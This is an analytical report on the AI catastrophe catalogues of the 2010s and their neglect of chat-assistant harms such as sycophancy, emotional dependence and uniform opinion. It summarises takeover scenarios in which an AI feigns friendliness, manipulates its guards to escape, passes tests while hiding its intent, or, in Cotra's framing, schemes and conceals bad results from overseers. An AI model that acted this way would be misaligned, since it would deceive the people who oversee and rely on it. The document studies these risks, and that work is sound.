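# Persuasion, companionship and sycophancy: what the AI catastrophe catalogues of the 2010s left out

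## What were the AI catastrophe catalogues of the 2010s, and what came after them?

During the 2010s a handful of researchers tried to catalogue the ways advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. Their catalogues, published as papers and book chapters, list routes to disaster and sort them by some principle, such as who or what is at fault, or how powerful the machine is. Most of the entries concern machines that nobody had built at the time. Some involve artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that performs at or above the human level in a wide variety of domains. Others involve superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive tasks.

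The AI that reached the general public from late 2022 was the chat assistant, a product that uses a language model to answer users in conversation. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are less capable than the superintelligence in the catalogues. More than a billion people now use the most popular one every week.

### The disjunctive argument

Kaj Sotala, who wrote or co-wrote several of the catalogues, gives a reason for making lists in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*. Most talk about the risks of AGI, he wrote, followed a single story in which a research group builds an AGI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Critics objected that a story with so many specific details is unlikely to come true as told. Sotala agrees, so he looks for other stories with the same ending. If A or B or C could happen,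 and any one of them would be bad enough, then doubts about A do little to rule out a catastrophe.

This is the disjunctive argument that catastrophe is more likely than any one scenario suggests, because any of many separate routes would suffice. In an invented example, five independent routes each have a 5% chance of leading to catastrophe. The chance of avoiding all five is 0.95^5, or about 77%, which leaves about a 23% chance of catastrophe by at least one route. Someone who considered the routes separately and dismissed each as unlikely would overlook this combined risk.

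The 23% figure assumes that the routes are independent, and real ones rarely are. If all five require somebody to first build a machine able to improve itself, they tend to come true together or not at all, and in the extreme case the total is 5%, the same as for a single route. The maximum is 25%, for routes that exclude one another, so 23% is close to the most that five such routes can give. The routes in the catalogues are linked. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, counted four ways for AIs to gain a decisive advantage over humans and warned that they were not mutually exclusive, since an AI that had gathered power slowly might later find a way to make itself far more powerful.

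Gaps in the list, by contrast, make the total too low. Adding two overlooked routes at 5% each would raise the 23% to about 30%, so anyone who argues this way needs a reasonably complete list. Overlooking a route also does practical damage, because nobody prepares for it.

### Six works, 2014 to 2018

Most of the later lists draw on *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Sotala summarizes its central argument in two steps: an AGI could become superintelligent, and superintelligence would let it take over the world. The other authors also kept using Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage", which means a lead in technology and other resources big enough for complete world domination.

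*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) mainly surveys remedies: actions society could take, external restraints on an AGI, and ways to design one that is safe from within. It opens with two arguments for taking the risk seriously. In the first, people hand over jobs and then decisions to AGIs until it becomes very hard to take them back. In the second, AGIs suddenly become far more numerous or more intelligent, for instance because one starts to rewrite its own software.

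Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, then asked how an AI comes to be dangerous. His *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) sorts the pathways into a grid of eight cells, by whether the AI becomes dangerous before or after its release and whether the cause is somebody's intention, a mistake, the environment, or the system's own development. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of published AI risks, took this grid as the starting point for its own sorting by cause. It gives the example of a person who uses a language model to write fake news for political gain, which belongs under "on purpose, after release". The fit is weak evidence of foresight, because a grid this general has room for harms its designer never considered.

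Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute borrowed a method from nuclear engineering. A fault tree puts the disaster at the top and works downwards through the events that could produce it. The branches join at gates: at an OR gate any one of the events below is enough, and at an AND gate all of them have to happen. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, which the journal published in 2017, set six conditions that must all hold:

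- superintelligence through self-improvement is possible;
- somebody builds the first self-improving AI;
- containment fails;
- human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail;
- the AI does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting.

The tree is a useful check on the disjunctive argument because that argument is about OR gates, and AND gates have the opposite effect on the overall probability. If each of the six conditions had an 80% chance of holding once the ones before it held, the chance of all six would be about 26%. Barrett and Baum give no such numbers because they found many of the quantities too uncertain.

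Sotala (2019) gave the argument its fullest treatment in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, a chapter published in 2018 in a volume dated 2019. His main addition was the idea of a crucial capability. He argued that an AI may be dangerous if it is very good at just one damaging thing, and his candidates were biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation. He also dropped the assumption that an AI has to escape. Its owners might release it for profit, or keep it officially confined to giving advice that nobody dares to ignore.

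The longest list was Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which sorted several dozen scenarios by how powerful the AI is and by whose agency is involved, from a programmer's error to wars between AIs. They complained that public debate concentrated on two extremes, mild harms such as unemployment and extinction by a superintelligence pursuing some random goal. They wanted to cover the scenarios in between, but conceded that their list probably missed some of the most serious risks.

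These authors defined catastrophe differently, so the same harm can count as one in one catalogue but not in another. Sotala and Yampolskiy require serious damage to human well-being on a global scale and ten million or more deaths, and Sotala kept that threshold in his chapter. Turchin and Denkenberger count only human extinction or the end of civilisation. Barrett and Baum decline to say what qualifies, except that their model does not treat humanity's loss of control over its own future as a catastrophe in itself.

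The lists also don't rank their entries by likelihood. Turchin and Denkenberger left the probabilities to future work. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject, describes this tradition of catastrophe analysis as hard to use for decisions such as which safeguards to put first. So the criticism that a catalogue gave a risk too little weight is mostly about attention, meaning whether the risk appears at all, in what form, and at what length.

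### What arrived, and what people do with it

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI, like the developers of rival assistants, had adjusted the underlying model towards answers that people rate higher, a step known as preference training. Its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 29, 2026) put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion, up from more than 900 million in its *Accelerating the next phase of AI* earlier that year. ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying customers by December, according to a Business Insider report relayed in Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Anthropic, the maker of Claude, disclosed about 40 million customers when it went public in November.

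OpenAI also claimed, in the earlier of its two announcements, that people spent four times as long with ChatGPT as with all other AI apps combined. If that is roughly right, figures on ChatGPT cover a large part of the public's use of chat assistants. But the figures come from the company that sells the product, and a weekly user may be someone who asks a single question that week.

The most detailed published breakdown of ChatGPT use is *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 working paper that OpenAI wrote with outside economists. *What ChatGPT Users Want* reports that the sample held 1.58 million messages from a time when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. Practical guidance and writing each made up about 28% of the messages, and searches for information made up another 21%. By June 2025, 73% of use was unrelated to work, up from 53% a year before, according to Tech.co's *73% of ChatGPT Uses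 Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI Study Finds*.

The share of messages that were plainly personal looks small. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports from the same study that 1.9% of messages dealt with relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% with games or role-play. The share is larger by a looser measure in OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, which divides messages into asking (49%), doing (40%) and expressing (11%), where expressing covers personal reflection, exploration and play.

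OpenAI's researchers called the 1.9% "fairly small", while The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched* notes that other research had ranked therapy among the core uses of chatbots. Both could be right. The 1.9% is a share of messages, so it doesn't show how many people turn to ChatGPT for comfort, or how often. At 2.5 billion messages a day, it comes to nearly 50 million. The study also covers only ChatGPT, which leaves out companion chatbots, products designed or used mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support.

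Later releases show the same broad pattern. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that guidance, writing and information still led in the second quarter of 2026, though messages about images and other media had grown to 7.8%. Outside work, asking remained the largest category. Some of the questions have also become more serious. An OpenAI product lead said in November that users had moved into health and finance over the past year, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. For anyone worried about influence on what people believe, all this asking matters more than the 1.9%, because an answer about whether a lump is serious or whether to sell the flat could change what a person does.

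### Five kinds of influence

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, by fair or unfair means. A man who can't decide whether to replace his gas boiler asks an assistant for the case for a heat pump, finds it convincing and orders one. That isn't necessarily wrong. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning. If the assistant had invented a government deadline to hurry him, it would have manipulated him into buying the same heat pump.

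Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user in ways that make its answers less accurate or its advice worse. For example, a user shares a plan to quit her job and open a shop, and the model calls the plan bold and well thought out even though it includes no figure for rent. The term describes a pattern in the answers and doesn't imply that the software wants to please.

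Researchers can mean several things by emotional dependence. Here it means relying on a chatbot for comfort or company in a way that the user finds hard to reduce and that displaces other relationships or the user's own judgement. Talking to a companion chatbot for an hour before bed doesn't by itself make a student dependent, but the student probably is dependent if they have stopped answering friends' calls to do it and have tried and failed to cut down.

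Homogenization is a fall in the variety of opinions, ideas or expression across a population. Unlike the other four, it cannot be seen in any single conversation. For example, if two hundred applicants ask the same assistant to improve their cover letters, every letter gets better, but the employer receives letters that read much alike.

This report tests the claim that the catalogues gave these five things too little weight, which could be wrong for two reasons. The catalogues may cover them more than their reputation suggests. Or the harms may be real but not belong in such a list, since a catalogue of ways to kill ten million people can reasonably omit bad advice about opening a shop. To answer the second objection, a critic has to show how influence spread over a billion users could add up to harm on the scale the catalogues covered. One possibility is an accumulative catastrophe, in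 which many smaller harms weaken a society until it collapses, with no single decisive event.

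## How did the catalogues picture manipulation?

Most of the authors treated manipulation as something an AI would do on its way to power. Bostrom gave it a prominent place in *Superintelligence*, in a chapter on six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8* summarizes what he thought each one was for:

- intelligence amplification: making itself smarter;
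- strategizing: reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition;
- social manipulation: escaping human control, getting support and steering people towards the actions it wants;
- hacking: stealing hardware and money, and escaping human control;
- technology research: creating military force, surveillance or space transport;
- economic productivity: earning money to spend on the takeover.

Sotala lists social manipulation twice in his summary table. It appears among the crucial capabilities, next to biological and cyber warfare, and as one of two ways an AI could escape confinement, the other being a technical weakness. But he also built four example scenarios from the table, and he doesn't name social manipulation as the source of the AI's power in any of them. The closest is a scenario in which a company's strategy AI nudges the company into more and more questionable decisions.

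The AI-box role-plays, informal games that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began in 2002, did much to shape the image of a machine talking its way out of confinement. One person played a confined AI and tried to get another person to release it, using only typed conversation.

The passages on manipulation share five assumptions: the manipulator has a goal, its skill is superhuman, its targets are few, the key moment is short, and the harm lies in what the manipulator does afterwards. The catalogues don't list these assumptions as a set, and they are much more firmly committed to some than to others.

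### The manipulator has a goal

*Superintelligence 8* describes Bostrom's takeover scenario in four phases. First, researchers build a "seed" AI that gets better at helping to improve itself. The AI then becomes the main force behind its own improvement and perhaps acquires whatever superpowers it still lacks. In the third phase, it prepares covertly: it makes a long-term plan, pretends to be nice and, if need be, escapes. Finally, it acts openly. The AI pretends to be nice only because this serves its plan.

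The word "escape" in Sotala's table reflects the same assumption. In the standard story, as he describes it, the developers want to keep the AI under control and the AI has a motive to break free. Sotala and Yampolskiy explain that an AI with almost any goal would have that motive, because extra resources are useful for nearly everything and an AI that survives can keep pursuing its goal. They expected this to lead to self-copying, breaking into other machines and seizing resources. They don't mention persuasion at that point, but the reasoning easily extends to it, since even a machine built to prove theorems could benefit from people's help.

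In Yampolskiy's own paper, the manipulating machine is a criminal's tool, serving its maker's goals rather than its own. He mentions machines that "lie, deceive and manipulate us" in only one sentence, at the end of a passage about software that commits crimes while shielding its creator from the law. The passage is in the cell of his grid for AI that somebody made dangerous on purpose before release. His examples are illegal markets, insider trading and tax evasion. He expected AI to automate practically every crime, and research on lying machines alarmed him for that reason.

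*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) develops a similar idea at much greater length, sorting threats into digital, physical and political security. In the section on political security, humans do the manipulating, with governments and other groups using AI to automate surveillance, write propaganda for particular audiences and fake video. Brundage and colleagues also expected attackers to get better at inferring people's moods and beliefs from data. They worried most about authoritarian states, but thought that democracies could also find it harder to sustain truthful public debate. The report still assumes that someone decides whom to influence and why, but the AI no longer needs a goal of its own.

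Turchin and Denkenberger come closest to describing manipulation without a hostile motive. They retell an example from the Polish science-fiction writer Stanisław Lem, who imagined an oracle AI, a system that only gives answers or advice. It recommends a type of toothpaste and, separately, a treatment for baldness. The two products activate two genes that are dangerous only in combination. Turchin and Denkenberger stress that the oracle has no wish to exterminate anybody. Humans had given it the goal of stopping population growth, and it searched among many options for the best way to do that.

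Their classification includes a category for AI that goes wrong without being an agent, such as an oracle whose prediction looks good but is bad. This is very different from Bostrom's scheming AI. But Lem's oracle is a limited precedent for an assistant that gives poor advice, because its operators had asked for something terrible.

### Its skill is superhuman

In *Superintelligence 8*, Bostrom counts an AI's skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. To have a superpower in persuasion, an AI would have to be more persuasive than the world's advertising agencies, political parties, churches and diplomatic services put together.

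On an ordinary reading, a system that persuades about as well as a competent salesman doesn't qualify as "super". But the definition is hard to apply to a system that holds a hundred million conversations at once, because it might have more influence in total than any human organisation without being remarkable in any single conversation. Whether it qualifies depends on whether volume counts as part of a capability, which the definition as given in the guide leaves open.

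Bostrom also thought that an AI with strong AI research skills might use them to build social skills it didn't start with. It could then go from socially awkward to very persuasive in a short time, without long practice with the public.

In a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to Bostrom's assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom compares a supercomputer and us to a man and a mouse, and Davis asks whether we might be more like an elephant and a mouse. He wasn't writing about persuasion in particular, but the doubt applies there too. An AI can know a great deal about people without being able to persuade them. A voter who has stopped listening, for example, will not change her mind because the argument got cleverer.

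Sotala loosened the assumption with his idea of crucial capabilities, asking what level of a given skill would make an AI dangerous. In his example of biological warfare, that level depends on how good the world's defences are. The same should hold for manipulation, where the defences would include people's scepticism and their habit of asking someone else before they act. The dangerous level is therefore an empirical question, and it could be well below superintelligence.

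Turchin and Denkenberger imagined an even less capable manipulator, a computer virus with some command of language. It would be "rather primitive" next to an AGI but good enough to trick users through chatbots into installing it. They had concluded from the text generators of the time that a program could write a convincing email without fully understanding what it wrote. Their account describes the technology that was about to arrive much better than anything in Bostrom's list of superpowers. They still thought superhuman skill was possible at a single task, and that a narrow system might write better phishing emails than people do.

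Elsewhere, the same paper describes an AI that would be very bad at manipulating people. Turchin and Denkenberger consider a "young" AI, slightly above the human level, that understands human psychology so poorly that it kills people to make its model of the world simpler and more predictable.

Yampolskiy more often describes an AI being manipulated than an AI manipulating people. Someone might deliberately feed it false information, or blackmail it by threatening a person it cares about. It might also catch a "cognitive (meme) virus", which he compares to what some cults do to people. His grid includes no superhuman persuader, although he does allow for an AI that hides its intentions.

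### Its targets are few

Bostrom and Sotala both treated social manipulation mainly as a way for an AI to escape confinement. For that, the AI has to win over only the people who guard it, which explains why so little in these passages concerns the public.

An AI might still need to manipulate only a few people after it escaped. Sotala pointed out that whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war with no more than human intelligence. This suggests that an AI able to sway that person would not need to influence anyone else. His summary table has a row for the number of AIs, single or multiple, but none for the number of people they influence.

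Yampolskiy describes how a confined AI could escape without persuading anyone. Again, a handful of people would be enough. Hackers might free it for their own purposes, or campaigners for machine rights might do so because they believe all intelligent beings should be free.

The later texts had abandoned this assumption more clearly than the other four. Turchin and Denkenberger describe a virus that has to trick many people into installing it. They also mention interference in elections, where the target is a whole electorate, and give the American election of 2016 as their example. They thought this kind of cyber warfare could lead to civil wars and global instability, with "some small probability" of causing the collapse of civilization.

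The same paper describes an AI that builds a doomsday weapon and threatens all of humanity at once, demanding power. But this is blackmail, which *Online Influence Campaigns* (Musulan, Xia and colleagues, 2025), a review of large-scale manipulation on the internet, would class as coercion because the threat closes off people's options.

Brundage and colleagues wrote about mass audiences throughout the political part of their report, and there were recent cases to consider. Musulan and colleagues describe two from 2016. The firm Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data to build psychological profiles of American voters for Donald Trump's campaign, and Russia's Internet Research Agency ran accounts that posed as left-leaning or right-leaning and attacked Hillary Clinton from both sides. A later Russian operation, Doppelganger, set monthly targets for Ukraine of 50,000 comments and 10 million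 engagements.

Those large numbers measure only effort and attention. Musulan and colleagues note that the effect of the 2016 campaigns on how people voted remains contested, and that no measure of Doppelganger's impact was available when they wrote. So by 2018 people could read about manipulation on the scale of a country. But the readers of such a campaign are still its targets, and they did not go to the Internet Research Agency for advice.

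### The key moment is short

In Turchin and Denkenberger's timeline, escape separates the "jailed AI" stage, when the machine has turned against its creators but they still control it, from the "hidden AI" stage, when it is loose on the internet but too weak to take over. A single successful lie could be enough for the AI to escape. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest, for example, that it might falsely predict a disaster and demand release to prevent it.

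They also expected the first AI to act in haste. They guessed that about 100 teams were working towards AGI and would succeed at evenly spaced times within two years of one another. The successes would then come about a week apart, so the first AI would have only that long before a rival appeared. They argued that it would not have time to search for an elegant plan and would probably choose something simple and brutal, such as provoking a nuclear war. Nor would such an AI have time for patient persuasion. The one-week deadline depends on their guesses, and a different spacing between the teams would give a very different figure.

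Sotala reached a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. An AI with rivals has a reason to act early, even if it will probably fail, because its chances could get worse if it waits. He was writing about the general question of when an AI would turn on people, but an AI that acts early also has less time to win them over.

Some of the deceptions last much longer. Yampolskiy allows for an AI that pretends to be harmless for years and passes every test while it waits to take over, and Bostrom's covert phase has no fixed length either. But these machines spend that time hiding. The people around them may keep their earlier beliefs about politics, medicine and their own lives. They are wrong only about the machine, and their mistake becomes dangerous when the machine stops pretending.

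A better counterexample is Sotala's officially confined AI whose advice nobody dares to ignore. Its influence comes from a record of never having been wrong, not from any single conversation. The AI need not deceive anyone, since the employees defer to it for reasons that make sense to each of them.

The human campaigns don't fit a short decisive moment very well either. The Internet Research Agency set up its accounts long before the 2016 election and kept them going afterwards. Musulan and colleagues report that after the election it switched to stirring up anti-Trump feeling among left-leaning users.

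### The harm is what it does afterwards

In Bostrom's scenario, any killing comes in the last phase, perhaps right at the start of it, so that nobody is left to resist. By then the AI no longer needs to manipulate people, and its earlier deception is a lesser complaint against it.

Sotala introduced the term "major strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to threaten a catastrophe, even if it falls short of world domination, and he counted social manipulation among the skills that could inflict major damage. Unlike a pathogen, which kills the people it infects, manipulation can contribute to ten million deaths only through what the manipulated people go on to do, such as launching missiles or refusing a vaccine. None of his four example scenarios describes that step. His table depends on the assumption that manipulation leads to such acts, because without it manipulation would look out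 of place next to plague.

Two passages in Yampolskiy's paper show how strong the habit was. One concerns affective computing, which means building computers that recognise emotion in people and display it themselves. Yampolskiy knew that most of this research aimed to make dealing with machines feel more natural, but he thought a machine taught to respond emotionally would be "quite dangerous" because emotion would disturb its own thinking. Later he gave the example of an AI that develops emotions and, like Robin Hood, steals from the rich to give to the poor. He didn't consider how a machine that seems to care might affect a lonely person who talks to it every evening.

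The other passage is about "tool AI", a system that only answers questions in some domain. Yampolskiy warned that even this could become extremely dangerous, because it might try to obtain more computing power at any cost. He had therefore considered both a machine that answers questions and a machine that shows feeling, which together come close to describing a companion chatbot, but he didn't look for harm in the conversation with either one.

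Turchin and Denkenberger openly excluded such harms, listing the "distortion of human values" with unemployment and accidents with self-driving cars among the undesirable outcomes that their article would not discuss. This was consistent with their definition of catastrophe, which covered only extinction and the end of civilization. But they did later describe narrow AI eroding human values as part of a slow decline of the human population. They also cited a Russian online "suicide game", which had allegedly led to the deaths of 130 teenagers, as an example of how a computer virus might manipulate people. The game did not involve AI, but in this example the messages do the harm directly.

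Sotala and Yampolskiy pass on a warning that a machine instructed to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible might alter people's brains so that they want only what is easy to provide. In this warning, that change is itself the catastrophe, even if nothing worse follows. But a machine would have to be far more capable than a chat assistant to rewire brains this way.

Brundage and colleagues came closer to describing harm through ordinary communication. They treated damage to public debate as a security threat in itself, whether or not anyone seized power afterwards. Propaganda and faked video could cause this damage by leaving citizens unable to agree on what had happened. However, Brundage and colleagues attributed the damage to people who intended it.

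## Who foresaw dependence, flattery or uniform opinion?

A critic who says the catalogues missed these harms has to show that the catalogues omit them and that someone writing at the time could have foreseen them. Dependence does appear in the catalogues, usually in a few lines and in an odd form, and people in other fields had been warning about it since the 1960s. The criticism is harder to make for flattery and uniform opinion, because few people described either clearly before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and most of those who did wrote shortly before it.

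### Near misses in the catalogues

Turchin and Denkenberger came closest with a scenario they call a "superaddictive drug", which need not be a chemical. They thought that AI-powered entertainment, combined with technology that alters the brain, might become so pleasurable that large numbers of people would withdraw from normal life. The means they list include social networks, "fembots" (robot women), virtual reality, games and designer drugs. Addicts would die younger and have fewer children. Turchin and Denkenberger thought this was already happening to some extent in Japan, where young recluses known as hikikomori were refusing to have families. They also called Facebook addiction a mild example of what might come, and blamed it on the AI behind the news feed.

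This passage drops nearly all the assumptions behind Bostrom's scheming manipulator. The AI has no goal of its own, and the classification lists the drug under tools and oracles, which lack agency. Anyone can become a victim. The harm comes from using the product and builds up over a century or so, as humans become something like an endangered species.

But the passage is only four sentences long, and it is about pleasure. It doesn't mention people asking the machine for advice or confiding in it. Turchin and Denkenberger also expected people to turn to the drug because mass unemployment had left them living on a basic income and feeling useless. Their account doesn't cover people with full-time jobs who talk to a chatbot after work.

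Sotala described a different kind of dependence. In his "gradual takeover", companies, governments and individuals voluntarily hand over functions to narrow AI systems. Upgrades give some systems general intelligence, which gradually come to make all the decisions. People know this is risky, but by then they have built too much around the machines to turn back, and the machines earn a profit and keep supplying "nice stuff". His example of an adviser whom nobody dares to contradict shows the same dependence inside a single company.

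Both of Sotala's scenarios describe habits that many users of chat assistants would recognise, and neither requires deception. But the dependence he describes is practical, so a firm that can't run its warehouses without an AI is dependent even if every employee dislikes the AI. The catastrophe in his scenarios comes later, when the AIs stop cooperating.

Stuart Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns in its abstract of people "simply becoming dependent" on a question-answering AI. He meant that a superintelligence could become too important to the economy or society for anyone to switch off.

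### ELIZA and the robots

People who built conversational machines had noticed users' emotional attachment to them long before anyone wrote a catalogue of AI catastrophes. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the first chatbot between 1964 and 1966, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World’s First Chatbot*.

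Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explained how little the program did. It scanned a sentence for keywords and chose the highest-ranked one. It then used a template attached to that keyword to cut the sentence into pieces, and fitted some of them into a stock reply. Given "It seems that you hate me", it could keep the word between "you" and "me" and type "What makes you think I hate you". If it found no keyword, it typed a filler such as "Please go on" or returned to something the user had said earlier.

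Weizenbaum had ELIZA imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can act ignorant without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose. That assumption lets the patient keep a "sense of being heard and understood". Some of Weizenbaum's subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human.

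In 1966, Weizenbaum worried that people would give computers too much credibility. They were increasingly making important decisions in response to computer output, and ELIZA showed how easily a program could create an illusion of understanding. He saw "a certain danger" in this, because people who believed that a program understood could easily come to believe that it had judgement too.

Weizenbaum was harsher ten years later, in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. *The Creator Who Turned Against His Creation* quotes its claim that a very short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". According to the University of St Andrews lecture notes *Joseph Weizenbaum*, he had been shocked, among other things, that people wanted to talk to ELIZA in private and that therapists suggested using such programs for automated therapy.

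People still react to chatbots much as ELIZA's users did. The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?*, a rereading of Weizenbaum's book, compares their reaction with a post by an OpenAI employee, who wrote that she "felt heard & warm" after talking to ChatGPT about stress and work-life balance. Weizenbaum had described ELIZA's users in almost the same words.

The 1966 paper even contains a trace of flattery. In the sample conversation, the user tells ELIZA "You don't argue with me", and the program asks why the user thinks so. ELIZA could not argue, since it had no opinions and only repeated users' own words back to them. But Weizenbaum presents the conversation only as a typical one, and the program neither praises the user nor endorses a bad plan, so this is at most a hint of sycophancy.

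In a 2009 workshop abstract, *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots*, the roboticist Scheutz warned that people form attachments to robots that the robots cannot return. Empathy and guilt usually stop human friends from exploiting each other, he argued, but a robot has no such feelings to restrain it. His example was a hacker who takes over a household robot and uses the owner's trust in it to sell products. Scheutz published a book chapter under the same title in 2011.

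Scheutz thought that social robots might "possibly completely destroy human societies". This claim is as large as any in the catalogues, and he made it before the six main ones appeared. But the abstract doesn't explain how an owner buying the wrong vacuum cleaner could lead to the end of a society. His remedy was to give robots something like feelings. Yampolskiy, who thought that emotions would make a machine more dangerous, would presumably have disagreed.

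Later work from the same laboratory is much calmer. In *Examining attachment to robots* (2022), Law, Chita-Tegmark and colleagues, including Scheutz, described risks ranging from poor use of the robot to deception and subconscious influence. They wanted to keep the benefits of attachment while limiting the damage.

Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology at MIT, got her evidence by observing people. In the summer of 2001, according to Catholic World Report's *The “dark heart” of human-robot companionship*, she and her colleagues observed about sixty children, aged 6 to 13, with two robots. Kismet made eye contact and facial expressions, and Cog looked towards the children and copied their arm movements. In her book *Alone Together* (2011), Turkle argued that people were becoming ready to accept machines as company because machines require so little of them, and were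 starting to expect less of one another. This is close to emotional dependence as the term is used here, which includes displacing other relationships.

By the end of the 2010s, the idea was familiar to people who wrote about robot ethics. In *Robots, Ethics, and Intimacy*, Borenstein and Arkin expected market forces and customer demand to help produce robots that people might become strongly attached to. The subtitle of Lanteigne's *Social Robots and Empathy* (2019), "The Harmful Effects of Always Getting What We Want", could also describe the harms of sycophancy.

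So anyone compiling the catalogues could have found emotional dependence discussed in print. But this literature was mostly about robots with faces and bodies, which were expensive and rare, while the product that reached a billion people was a text box.

### AI safety researchers come round to the subject

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, brought a related idea into the debate about AI risk in *Human Compatible* (2019). If an algorithm that chooses what people see on social media is rewarded for clicks, it can get more of them by learning what a user likes, or by changing the user into someone whose clicks are easier to predict. Russell thought that this could push people towards extreme views, because extremists are more predictable. This could happen without anyone intending it, and without the algorithm having a model of human minds. He also worried that people who let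 machines run their civilisation would lose the ability to run it themselves.

Social media may not actually have done this to people. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher whose forecasts are discussed below, thought it probably did not increase polarisation at all. Russell's mechanism could still work in a product that had more of people's attention, and a chat assistant that companies adjust according to users' ratings would be an obvious candidate. But his example was a feed, which selects things other people have written.

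By 2020 some writers on AI safety were treating persuasion as a danger that might arrive before AGI. They imagined chatbots with millions of daily users, constantly adjusted to keep people engaged, which somebody might later retrain to promote a government or an ideology. Most of them expected societies to become somewhat worse at reasoning rather than to go mad, and feared that this would make every other problem harder to deal with, including dangerous AI.

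The word "sycophant" appeared the following year in Ajeya Cotra's *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021), which compares humanity to an eight-year-old who has inherited a huge company and must hire an adult to run it. Some candidates are saints, who want to help, some are schemers with their own plans, and some are sycophants, who do whatever pleases the child in the short term, regardless of the effect on the company. Cotra argued that training a model on human approval might produce any of the three, and that they could all look alike in the interview.

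However, the sycophants she was worried about are powerful systems that run companies, carry out long projects and hide the bad results from their overseers. A model that praises a weak business plan is a much smaller problem, but it has the same cause. In both cases, training rewards the model for winning approval, which isn't always a sign of good work.

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, listed 21 risks, including a group related to conversation. People might take a fluent system for something like a person, trust it too much and tell it private things, and somebody could use that trust to nudge or manipulate them. The paper also warned that models could fix in place the norms of the time when their training data was collected, which touches on uniform opinion. It addressed the right subject at nearly the right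 time, but it dealt with ordinary harms and did not try to list catastrophes.

### Barnes's bots

Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), which she based heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman, came closest to foreseeing these problems. She began with reasons to doubt the risk. There were no clear examples of cheap ways to change many people's minds, and only about 5% of Americans had switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. Evolution should also have made people hard for strangers to manipulate, because easily manipulated people would have fared badly.

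But friends and partners probably influence people much more than advertisements do, though each of them can talk to only a few people. Barnes concluded that an AI could have a very large effect without superhuman skill if people spent a lot of time with it. This reverses the catalogues' usual picture, because the AI would talk to a huge number of people for months or years and need only be about as persuasive as a partner.

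She defined two kinds of "moderately competent persuasion", and each definition sets a test:

- A companion bot is an AI persona tailored to one person. After some months of free use, there is about a 50% chance that the person has formed an emotional bond with it and wants to continue. It affects the person's opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic, opinionated partner would, and whoever controls the bot can choose the opinions.
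- An assistant bot is an AI assistant tailored to one person, which gives correct and relevant answers about daily life where the person can check them. Because of this record, there is about a 50% chance that the person turns to it for advice and expects it to be more reliable than human friends on questions that he or she cannot check. The person also lets it filter the news and finds it hard to switch to another product.

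Barnes gave each bot a 30% chance of being something developers could build, with about $100 million of effort on top of general progress, at least a year before AI became capable of long-term strategic planning. Without that lead, she thought, the risk from power-seeking AI would matter more. She gave 15% to a stronger kind of persuasion, in which a person who knows that the AI may be lying still ends up trusting it above other sources. She called all these figures "very made-up numbers".

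She thought the necessary data would be cheap. At $20 an hour, $100 million buys five million hours of people's time, or 30 million ten-minute conversations.

Her warning about flattery is the clearest of any before ChatGPT. She wrote that even if nobody set out to build a persuasive system, companies might train their models on "naive customer feedback", meaning whatever users like. The models would then tend to tell people what they want to hear and reinforce what they already believe. It is easier to ask people whether an answer persuaded them than to have an expert check whether it was correct. In one of her scenarios, assistants learn to give good arguments for the user's side of a controversy and weak ones for the other side, because those answers get the best ratings.

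She then estimated that persuasion, counted as a separate problem, was "maybe 10x smaller" than standard alignment failure, in which an AI pursues goals that its makers didn't intend. She also suggested that about a quarter of alignment-style catastrophes would involve society-wide persuasion. She was cautious partly because people had often predicted that some new medium would ruin public reasoning, and she thought they had mostly been wrong.

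### The forecasts five years on

Barnes sketched pessimistic, central and optimistic futures at five and ten years, with the five-year versions set in 2026. She expected assistants to develop more slowly than they did. Her central scenario for 2026 has useful but obviously limited assistants, and good, widely used assistants appear at ten years in both her pessimistic and optimistic scenarios. ChatGPT passed a billion weekly users in 2026.

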